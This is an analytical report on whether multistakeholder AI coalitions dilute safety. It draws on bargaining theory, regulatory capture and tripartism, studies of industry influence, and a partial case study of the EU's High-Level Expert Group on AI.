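# Do large multistakeholder AI coalitions weaken or advance safety?

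## What these coalitions are and how to tell whether they weaken safety

A multistakeholder coalition is a permanent or temporary body in which companies, governments, academics and civil society groups jointly produce advice, rules or commitments. In artificial intelligence (AI), these coalitions write ethical guidelines, technical standards, codes of practice and public pledges. They differ from multilateral bodies, such as treaty conferences, where national governments deal only with one another. The newer multistakeholder model has become a major alternative to the multilateral one, and sometimes a challenge to it, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019).

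Governments have a practical reason to invite companies, because officials who write rules without the developers know rather little about what they are regulating. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. But the developers also sell the technology, and strict rules may cost them money. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes policy serve the industry instead of the public. Defenders point to the record of corporatism, in which the state negotiates policy with recognised organisations such as employers and unions. The two sides dispute whether AI coalitions favour promoting the technology over caution about it.

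### Four forms of coalition

The standard academic definition, from Raymond and DeNardis's *Multistakeholderism* (2015), requires at least two classes of actors to work together on an issue they regard as public and to share authority under agreed procedures. The classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. These can combine in 11 ways, and members can hold equal or unequal powers, which makes 22 possible types. A reader therefore learns little from the word "multistakeholder" alone, and Raymond and DeNardis warn that actors can use it to conceal their own agendas.

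They also exclude any body in which one party commands the others. Read strictly, that would rule out some government advisory groups, since the government can ignore their advice. A looser definition works better for AI, because much of what the coalitions produce is advice. These coalitions commonly take four forms.

- An advisory group writes recommendations, and somebody else decides. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, set up an early example after a 2003 summit: a working group of 40 people from governments, business and civil society, whose task was to define "internet governance".
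- A membership consortium is a standing organisation with its own board and programme. The Partnership on AI is one. Six companies founded it in 2016, and most of its partners are civil society organisations, according to *Regulating Reality* (2025).
- In a rule-drafting process the participants negotiate a text for companies to follow, sometimes with auditors to check on them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, works this way.
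- A summit gathers political leaders, company executives and others for a day or two and usually ends in a declaration or a set of pledges. The series on AI began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

The forms overlap in practice. For example, the governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific advisory report. But the form affects how much harm a weak text does. No safeguard is lost when a government ignores a timid report from an advisory group, but when a drafting body removes a duty to test, companies no longer have to meet it.

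### Precaution and promotion

Precaution here means work to find, limit or prevent harm from AI, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or collecting accident reports. Promotion means work to speed up AI development, investment or adoption, such as helping hospitals buy AI tools. Neither term is meant as praise or criticism.

A single document often promotes both safety and the use of AI. At the May 2024 summit in Seoul, governments advocated "risk-based approaches" that "foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems" and undertook to support practical applications of AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration* says the aims of the AI Governance Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 members, include both guardrails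 for advanced systems and more knowledge about applying generative AI in every industry.

People are more likely to use a technology they trust, so safety work can speed adoption. This is a respectable argument for pursuing safety and adoption together, but a coalition can also use it to label almost anything as safety work. Readers can judge a coalition's text better by asking what each clause obliges someone to do, and which aim takes priority when the two conflict, than by counting mentions of risk.

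A coalition with many varied members could favour either wider access to AI or tighter restrictions, so we also can't tell from its membership alone whether it weakens safety. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in decisions about it, and shows that the two can conflict. For example, relatively few people would benefit from using an AI drug-discovery tool directly, while a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a real say, it might well choose to restrict the tool.

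### Two kinds of safety

"Safety" can mean protection from catastrophic risks or from harms to rights, such as discrimination by a hiring system, intrusive surveillance or leaks of private data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one catastrophic risk, loss of control, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

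Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all work aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice often treat bias and privacy as outside their field. Studies of the research literature partly support this. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, using "safety" mainly for catastrophic risks and technical problems and "ethics" mainly for fairness and present harms. They found that 83 percent of collaborations in their author network were within one group. That figure probably overstates the gap, because they classified authors by counting keywords, and about half of those with two or more papers came out as mixed.

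In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which both camps attend the same forum and state their priorities, but nobody raises the hard questions about how these fit together. They acknowledge that this helps broad alliances form. It also means that an alliance can include a dozen safety experts and nobody who works on discrimination, or the reverse.

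So a coalition can strengthen one kind of safety while it neglects the other. The governments at Bletchley Park named both in their declaration. The scientific report they commissioned covered bias, privacy and copyright in its 2025 edition, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that other bodies, including a UN scientific panel, deal with the broader concerns. Whether anything was lost depends on how well those bodies cover them. The 2026 edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so its scope does not exactly match the division between the two kinds of safety.

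A sharper case comes from a government body rather than a coalition. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised more work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The minister responsible disputed that this was a retreat, saying in a statement to the UK Parliament that the institute's work had never centred on bias and that his department handled such questions elsewhere. By his account the change did not weaken rights, though it did make clear which harms the institute would not focus on.

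### Membership, agenda and outputs

Comparing coalitions requires the same facts about each, and the simplest is the share of seats held by companies, governments, academics and civil society. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international standard-setting coalitions. Among those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 percent gave seats to both industry and civil society, 40 percent to governments, and only 13 percent to representatives of the people the standards were supposed to protect.

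A coalition's membership list can make it look more balanced than it is. In the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the researcher Nanjira Sambuli points out that a company may fund the civil society groups that take part alongside it, so that seemingly varied members promote the same position. Annan's working group included governments, business and civil society, but Raymond and DeNardis found that most of its 40 members were senior government officials. The United States did not take part, and the organisations that ran the internet's standards and addresses had no representatives.

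Agenda means who sets a coalition's mandate and who writes its documents. The government, company group or charity that founds a coalition normally decides what it may discuss and whom to invite. Political scientists call this kind of influence the second face of power (Dür 2008, *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*). Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European law pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that lobbyists had no effect, when they had shaped the proposal before it was published. Authorship matters just as much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, but an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The companies would have had far more influence as co-authors with a veto.

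Outputs are the texts a coalition produces and what happens afterwards. They can be judged by whether a clause uses "must" or "should consider", whether an outsider can check it, and whether anyone complied. After a decade of research, MSI Integrity concluded that many of the coalitions it studied had weak or narrow standards, that their methods for detecting abuses were inadequate, and that there was little evidence that they protected people. They did better as places for learning and building trust. Nearly all of them dealt with farming, mining or consumer goods, and only one belonged to the technology sector, so the study gives reason for caution about AI coalitions but little direct evidence about them.

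### The baseline problem

Dilution means that safety content is weaker than a stated baseline, which might be an earlier draft of the same text, what safety advocates asked for, or what would have happened without the coalition. The same content can be weaker than one of these baselines and stronger than another.

Suppose a coalition is writing a rule on how long outside testers may examine a new AI model before its release. The first draft gives them 20 days, and safety groups have asked for 60. After months of talks, the members settle on 15. Without the coalition, companies might have given testers no time at all, or parliament might have passed a bill that guaranteed 30 days.

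| Baseline | Days for testers | The agreed 15 days look |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 20 | weaker |
| What safety groups asked for | 60 | much weaker |
| No coalition, and no rule | 0 | stronger |
| No coalition, and the bill passes | 30 | weaker |

If company staff write the first draft instead and open with 5 days, the same 15-day result is three times the opening figure and looks like a victory for safety, even though it is half the 30 days the bill would have given.

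Students of environmental treaties have worked on this problem for decades. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, separate two questions. Comparing the actual result with the likely result under no treaty shows whether the treaty mattered. Comparing it with the best achievable result shows whether the problem is solved. One version of their method combines both in a single score:

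effectiveness = (actual result − result with no treaty) ÷ (best result − result with no treaty)

The score runs from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for the best possible outcome. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), Helm and Sprinz applied it to two European air pollution treaties. They found that both had done some good but fell well short of the best possible outcome, a result that supporters and critics of the treaties could each have cited.

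We can treat the safety groups' 60 days as the best result in the invented case. The coalition then scores 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25, if the alternative was no rule. If the alternative was the bill, it scores −15 ÷ 30, or −0.5. That is below the scale's minimum, because the scale doesn't allow for an agreement that makes things worse than having none.

Each baseline has a weakness. Drafters can pad a first version with demands they expect to trade away, or soften it before anyone outside sees it. Safety advocates may ask for more than they hope to get, and their two camps ask for different things. The no-coalition baseline is closest to what people want to know, but nobody can observe it. The political scientist Oran Young objected to the treaty method partly on this ground, arguing that researchers give a treaty too much credit if they assume that nobody would have cooperated without it. Hovi and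 colleagues thought the objection too sweeping, since some cooperation can arise without a treaty even in their models, but they accepted that the estimates are difficult. The same caution applies to AI, because companies would probably do some testing even without a coalition.

Whether a coalition has weakened safety depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if its members agree on nothing. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, found that assessments of lobbyists' success depended on whether the researcher took the fallback into account. Dür adds that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. This applies to safety groups as well as companies. For example, a charity that sees a testing period cut from 20 days to 15 may have stopped others from removing it entirely.

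### The choice of cases

The following sections cover AI coalitions from the European Union, the United States, China, the Netherlands and Singapore, as well as the international summits. They differ in who convened them, what form they took and how much law stood behind them, which makes it easier to see whether any of these affects the outcome. Because AI coalitions are young, the report also covers coalitions in chemicals and forestry, where there have been decades to see whether companies keep their promises.

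These cases are not a random sample. Sambuli put the number of soft-law mechanisms (rules without legal force) in technology governance at around 600 in 2021, and many of them invoke the multistakeholder idea. Well-known coalitions with public records are easier to study than obscure ones, and Dür warns that case studies of influence tend to favour decisions that caused open conflict. The sample therefore probably misses coalitions that quietly did useful work or quietly did nothing. The cases can help explain how dilution happens and what makes it more likely, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all AI coalitions weaken safety.

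## What theories of bargaining and capture predict

Most of the theory that applies to AI coalitions comes from studies of other subjects, such as wage talks, pollution treaties and factory inspections. Theories of bargaining deal with what a group can agree on when its members want different things, and theories of capture with how an industry gains influence over the people meant to supervise it. Either process can produce a weak agreement, but the remedies differ. A tougher fallback if talks fail, or a different voting rule, can overcome one reluctant member with a veto, though neither will help much if the officials have come to see the problem as the industry does.

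### Corporatism and encompassing organisations

Research on corporatism gives the most favourable view of large negotiated bargains. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter defined the term in *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). In his account, the state recognises only a few organisations and gives each the sole right to represent its part of society. In return, the state gets some control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. Schmitter contrasted this with pluralism, where any number of groups compete for members and officials' attention.

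Wolfgang Streeck and Schmitter extended the idea in *Private Interest Government* (1985). They describe an arrangement in which an industry association makes and enforces rules for its own members. The state allows this because the association knows the trade and can reach firms that inspectors can't. Although their theory is friendly to self-regulation, they argue that the state usually has to threaten to step in if the association fails, and that firms accept the association's discipline because they prefer it to state intervention.

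The economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason for optimism in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He argued that "encompassing" organisations, whose members make up a large part of society, behave better because their members bear more of the harm they cause. Suppose an organisation's members earn a share *s* of national income, and it can obtain a policy that brings them a gain *G* but costs society *L*. The members bear *s* × *L* of that cost, so they profit whenever *G* is greater than *s* × *L*. Members who earn 1 percent of national income can therefore profit from a policy that costs society almost 100 times what they gain, while members who earn a third profit only if the cost is less than three times their gain.

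An AI coalition with 200 members from every sector usually isn't encompassing in Olson's sense, because he meant an organisation that decides as one body and whose members share the results. In most AI coalitions, each company speaks for itself and still compares its own gain with its own small share of the harm. Few members can commit anyone else. An employers' federation can sign a wage deal for thousands of firms, while a university laboratory or a privacy charity can promise only its own conduct. Corporatism therefore supports optimism mainly about coalitions that can bind their members and have a government ready to act if they don't.

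### The least ambitious program

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, drew a gloomier conclusion from international negotiations. His "law of the least ambitious program", first published in 1980, holds that when all the important parties must agree, they can do no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) explain that the law assumes decisions need unanimity or consensus, the parties weigh the consequences rationally, and each cares only about its own results. Underdal also assumed that the parties judge each proposal on its own merits, without trading it against something else.

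Each assumption can fail. Underdal later added that only a "pivotal" party, one the agreement cannot do without, has a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force although the United States had rejected it. Other parties can also compensate reluctant parties or wear them down. In the 1980s, European talks on pollution from large power plants required unanimity, and Britain was the least willing member. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, and Britain, now isolated, gave way.

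In an AI coalition, the developer of one of the most capable models is probably pivotal, while a small consultancy probably isn't. The reluctance of pivotal members should therefore predict the agreement's text better than the number of members does. The formal voting rule can also be a poor guide to how decisions are made, because negotiators often seek consensus even when they are free to vote. Hovi and Sprinz report that, in a database of environmental agreements, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47 percent of cases but the actual practice in 79 percent.

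### A worked example

An invented example shows how the voting rule and the fallback work together. Five members are negotiating one safety rule for all AI developers. Their ideal levels of strictness are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where higher numbers are stricter. The member at 9 could be a charity, or a company that already tests heavily and wants its rivals to bear the same cost.

Each member accepts any text that is at least as close to its ideal as the fallback is, where the fallback is the outcome if the talks fail. In symbols, a member with ideal *x* accepts a text *t* when |*t* − *x*| ≤ |*f* − *x*|, where *f* is the fallback. A fallback of 0 means no rule, and a fallback of 6 means a law of strictness 6.

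| Member's ideal | Accepts, if the fallback is 0 | Accepts, if the fallback is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 0 to 14 | 6 to 8 |
| 9 | 0 to 18 | 6 to 12 |
| All five together | 0 to 4 | only 6 |
| A newcomer at 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |

With no law behind the talks and a veto for every member, nothing above 4 can pass, although the average ideal is 5.2. Adding a sixth member with an ideal of 1 would lower the ceiling to 2, but adding one with an ideal of 8 would leave it at 4, because the member at 2 would still refuse anything higher. Safety groups that join such a consensus body can argue for the top of the available range, but their votes can't raise the ceiling.

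If the fallback is the current law, set at 6, then 6 is the only text every member will accept. The members whose ideals are 2, 3 and 5 refuse anything stricter than the law, and those whose ideals are 7 and 9 refuse anything weaker. Adding the newcomer, whose ideal is 1, doesn't change this. Any other fallback between the lowest and highest ideals would also be the only acceptable text. If the lenient members persuaded parliament to cut the law from 6 to 3, the coalition's text would therefore fall to 3 as well, even though no member had changed their mind. Companies in such a coalition have good reason to lobby against the law rather than the text.

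Hovi and Sprinz describe the same effect for rules already in force. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions against Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions existed, no member could lift them alone. A veto that could have stopped a strict rule from passing can also stop its repeal. But real laws are vaguer than the 6 in the example, and companies may disagree with regulators about what would happen if talks broke down.

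Majority voting changes both results. If the five members can propose any amendment and three votes are enough, they end at 5, the middle ideal, which is higher than the ceiling of 4 under unanimity. The members at 5, 7 and 9 prefer 5 to anything lower, and those at 2, 3 and 5 prefer it to anything higher. But the three lenient members could also use their majority to replace a law of 6 with a text of 5, if the law allowed the coalition to replace it. Majority voting therefore helps safety when the starting point is weak but can hurt it when the starting point is strong. European governments benefited from majority voting in the late 1980s, after their talks on catalytic converters for small cars had stalled under unanimity. Hovi and Sprinz report that an ambitious rule became possible once the governments could decide by majority.

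The outcome also depends on who can make proposals. Suppose only the chair may propose a text, and the others must choose between that text and no rule. A chair at 9 could get 9 through with the votes of the members at 5 and 7. A chair at 2 could get 2, and everyone would vote for it. Under unanimity, the chair at 9 would get only 4, while the chair at 2 would still get 2. Whoever convenes the coalition and picks the chair may therefore affect the outcome more than several ordinary members do.

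The example so far assumes that nobody can leave. If the text is a voluntary commitment, the member at 2 will leave after a majority decision of 5, because having no rule is closer to its ideal, while the others will stay. But if a company that leaves falls under a law set at 6, the member at 2 has no reason to go, since it likes the law even less than the text. *Abiding by the Vote*, by Schneider and Slantchev, models groups whose members can ignore both the result and their own vote. In this model, the losing side can also spend resources to oppose the decision. Members can create ways to enforce a vote, but these work only if the members expect to deal with one another for a long time.

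### Breadth and depth

Because members can leave, a coalition has to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one, which demands more of them. In the example, a voluntary text of 4 keeps all five members, a text of 6 keeps four, and a text of 10 keeps three.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom drew on this kind of trade-off to recommend that countries wanting deep cooperation start with a small group of the willing and admit others later. Suppose the members at 7 and 9 first settle on 8. The member at 5 then joins because it prefers 8 to no rule, while those at 2 and 3 stay out. That leaves three members at 8, compared with five at 4 if everybody had negotiated together from the start. If changes need unanimity, the member at 5 can't weaken the rule after joining.

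Whether this is safer depends on what the outsiders do. A strict agreement among three careful companies gives little protection if the two that stay out are building the most dangerous systems.

Michael Gilligan objected in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off depends on requiring everyone to adopt the same policy. If members can make different commitments, a lenient newcomer need not weaken anyone else's. In the example, each member could pledge its own ideal level, and a newcomer at 1 would not change the other five pledges. A coalition in which every company publishes its own safety plan comes close to this arrangement.

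Gilligan's argument limits the trade-off to agreements that set the same terms for every member, but separate pledges also have drawbacks. Companies may promise only what they already intended to do. Strict members may also cut back when they see rivals doing less, particularly if they wanted a common rule to protect themselves from cheaper competitors.

### Forms of regulatory capture

Bargaining models assume that members know what they want and that officials want what is good for the public. Theories of capture drop the second assumption. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, price controls or barriers to new competitors. They tend to get them because a few firms each gain a great deal, while millions of consumers each lose too little to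 notice or organise against it.

Captured regulation can therefore be strict. An expensive licence may suit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford one. So the strictness or leniency of a text on AI safety doesn't prove whether industry influenced its drafters.

Writers disagree about how well this classic version fits AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may make capture more likely, because innovation is fast and a few firms hold most of the resources and expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It adds that lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose livelihoods AI threatens, could also sway a central AI regulator. Rules written to protect those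 groups might slow the adoption of AI without making it any safer.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as industry influence on policymakers that leads to an outcome against the public interest, which can be a weak rule or no rule. It distinguishes several routes to capture, two of which matter particularly for coalitions.

In information capture, companies shape what policymakers know. A company can withhold facts about a model, offer only flattering examples, or bury officials in more material than they can read. It can also persuade them to discuss some problems and not others. Cultural capture works through shared backgrounds, friendships and admiration. Officials may adopt the industry's assumptions without receiving any favour in return. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about politicians who wanted to be close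 to "the cool tech CEO".

A coalition exists partly so that companies can give officials information, and its regular meetings give people time to become friends. Officials also get good advice this way, so not all of this is harmful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed useful expert information with points that served the company.

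### Tripartism and its limits

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, tried to keep the benefits of close relationships between regulators and firms while guarding against capture. Inspectors who deal with the same firms for years can learn to trust them and drop pointless demands, but this familiarity also makes capture and bribery easier. Agencies can prevent this by rotating inspectors, though they then lose the trust.

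They start from a pollution example by the political scientist John Scholz. In it, a firm can comply with a rule's purpose or evade it, and a regulatory agency can be flexible or enforce every detail. Its figures are the tons of sulphur removed each year and the firm's yearly cost.

| | Flexible agency | Agency enforces every detail |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
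| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although cooperation would give cleaner air for less money. Over repeated encounters, they can sustain cooperation if each punishes the other's bad behaviour and forgives it once it stops.

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as an agency that begins to count the firm's interests as partly its own. The effects depend on how the two sides dealt with each other before capture. If they were cooperating, a captured agency may stop punishing evasion, so pollution rises and the arrangement becomes less efficient. If they were hostile, the agency may start to tolerate cheating, which saves the firm money at the public's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "zero-sum" capture, though they think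 it will often do more harm than good. But a hostile agency may also become reasonable and stop harassing a firm that is doing real work. They call this "efficient capture" because both sides gain.

The payoffs determine how much sympathy each change requires. On a scale common to both sides, *T* is the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual hostility and *S* for being exploited. The weight that the agency gives to the firm's interests is α, which ranges from 0 to 1. The agency stops harassing a cooperative firm when α exceeds (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *S*), and it stops punishing a cheat when α exceeds (*P* − *S*) ÷ (*T* − *S*). If *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 5, 3, 1 and 0, those thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2, so as its sympathy grows, the agency stops punishing cheats before it stops harassing cooperative firms. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the order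 is reversed, so a little sympathy for industry may do good in one setting and harm in another.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is tripartism, which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. It can then act against a firm or against a regulator that lets the firm off. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, receives the report and can take legal action if the inspector does nothing. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the time Ayres and Braithwaite wrote. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

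Companies can also capture the group meant to guard against capture, as Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge. They would make that group replaceable rather than add another guard, which would need watching too. They want other groups to be able to compete for its seat, members to be able to vote out their representatives, and both to be able to see what the representatives agreed to.

*Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, describes how Australia's federation of consumer organisations did something similar with little money. It sat on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It declined seats on some others but asked for their drafts and minutes, which let those committees know it might still turn up.

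The scheme fails when the third party lacks organisation or information. Ayres and Braithwaite say legal rights are not enough, and the state may have to pay for technical experts. This is a serious difficulty in AI, where a small charity can rarely test a company's unreleased model. Industry funding can also make a group timid, and a convener can pick a group it expects to be agreeable. *Tripartism* mentions a proposal by Schmitter to give every citizen a voucher to spend on an interest group, so that the state could offer seats to the groups that received the most vouchers.

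*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Tripartism also fits AI coalitions poorly. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for enforcing rules that a legislature had already settled, and thought a single public interest group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones, whereas AI coalitions mostly write texts. Civil society members of these coalitions often have a seat but lack the information or legal powers that full tripartism would give them, so a disappointing result would tell us little about whether full tripartism works.

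### Evidence from AI policy

Three studies have looked for these kinds of influence in AI policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most.

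| Method of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most worried about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. Although many disliked the level of industry influence, most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

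One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Another said the period before anyone drafts a law may matter most, because it fixes how people frame the problem. If so, a coalition's agreed text could influence later laws even if it isn't binding. The counts should be read with caution, because showing people a list encourages them to recognise the items on it. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting suggest that people who work on AI policy are familiar with it, but don't measure how much effect it had.

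*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One mechanism particularly relevant to coalitions is the use of consortia that set standards without other affected groups. The most common justification for industry's positions, present in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

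The choice of articles affected these results considerably. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the Reuters set. Two people coded each article, and before discussion they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They later settled their differences, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team might produce a rather different count. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. In many instances, companies ignored or stretched existing privacy, copyright or competition law, which may be serious misconduct but doesn't show that anyone captured a regulator.

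A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did. Commenters of every type cited their own work, but 38 commenters, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society organisations, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

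Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That seems right for the version in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named that tactic. But several complained that companies withhold information, and a company that does so would also cite few sources. Tran and colleagues' study can't distinguish a business with little influence from one that makes its case in private meetings.

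All three studies are better evidence of attempts at influence than of their effects. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring a harmful outcome and a causal link to industry, and interviews or news stories can rarely establish either. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show correlations or causal effects. News reports can also miss the quiet agenda-setting that Dür warned about. A rule that matches a company's wishes is weak evidence of influence if officials would have written it anyway.

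Officials can also consider outside views without changing a rule in response. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love on 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a public comment, it did not change the binding text.

Measuring an effect runs into the baseline problem again. Researchers could compare clauses companies opposed with similar clauses they ignored, or compare drafts from before and after companies joined. Neither method is conclusive, since companies tend to fight hardest over the clauses that matter most, but either would give better evidence of an effect than a count of lobbying tactics.

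### Predictions for the cases

The theories lead to different expectations about real coalitions, and in places they conflict.

- When a coalition decides by consensus and has no law behind it, its text should stay close to what its least willing indispensable member already accepts. New members should weaken the text or leave it unchanged. A large coalition that agreed on costly new tests for its leading companies would be evidence against this.
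- If a binding law applies when talks fail, the number of members should matter much less than the content of the law. Companies should put effort into delaying or softening the law itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a good test.
- Voluntary pledges by a few committed companies should demand more than pledges that dozens sign, provided that everyone signs the same text. The difference should shrink when each company sets its own commitments. The older coalitions in chemicals and forestry can show whether members keep such promises over decades.
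- If agenda-setting is as important as the interviewed experts believe, the greatest losses should come before drafting starts. Coalitions that companies founded should omit whole subjects, such as when not to release a model, more often than they treat them weakly. A comparison of successive drafts would miss this.
- Stigler's theory allows for strict texts that mainly burden smaller firms. It would gain support if large companies backed expensive requirements that they already met and opposed those that would change their own plans.
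- Ayres and Braithwaite would expect civil society members to make a difference where they can see the companies' evidence and act on it, and much less where they only have seats. The bargaining model is more pessimistic, because with no law as a fallback even a well-informed safety group with a veto can't raise the ceiling. A coalition that produced a much stronger text after admitting such a group, with no threat of legislation, would favour Ayres and Braithwaite.

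## The European Union's expert group on AI and its AI Alliance

In June 2018 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society and could only give advice. At the same time the Commission opened the European AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could comment on the group's work. The EU later passed a binding law, the AI Act, on many of the same subjects, so we can compare what the group left out of its guidelines with what lawmakers required.

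### A mandate with two aims

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 called for more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The group's mandate also combined promotion and precaution. Its members had to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for governments and EU institutions.

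*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of their work. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process well but had some stake in defending it. The members had six months to write a first draft of the guidelines and nine to finish them. Another Commission expert group with a nine-month deadline had only nine members.

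The rules of procedure called for consensus, with a vote only if the members couldn't reach it. Members who disagreed could withhold their signature and write a dissent. None did, although the group added a note that not every member agreed with every statement. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. It also let a determined minority block what others wanted, as Underdal's law predicts.

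### Industry's share of the seats

*AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), a set of slides for the European Parliament, lists 23 initial members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of only four philosophers in the group. After some members left, the final 50 included 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities, according to *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, explained that the group also covered investment and deployment, and that the Commission had wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors.

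Critics get higher figures by counting differently. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* added the lobbying associations to the companies and got 26 of 52. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 people, probably because the total included members who had been replaced. At least nine of the others worked for institutions with funding ties to large technology companies.

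| Who counts as industry | Members | Industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, at the start (Metzinger) | 52 | 23 | 44% |
| Industry, at the end (Breton) | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Companies and their associations (Klöver and Fanta) | 52 | 26 | 50% |
| Business members plus those with institutional funding ties (EUobserver's figures, added together) | 56 | at least 35 | at least 62% |

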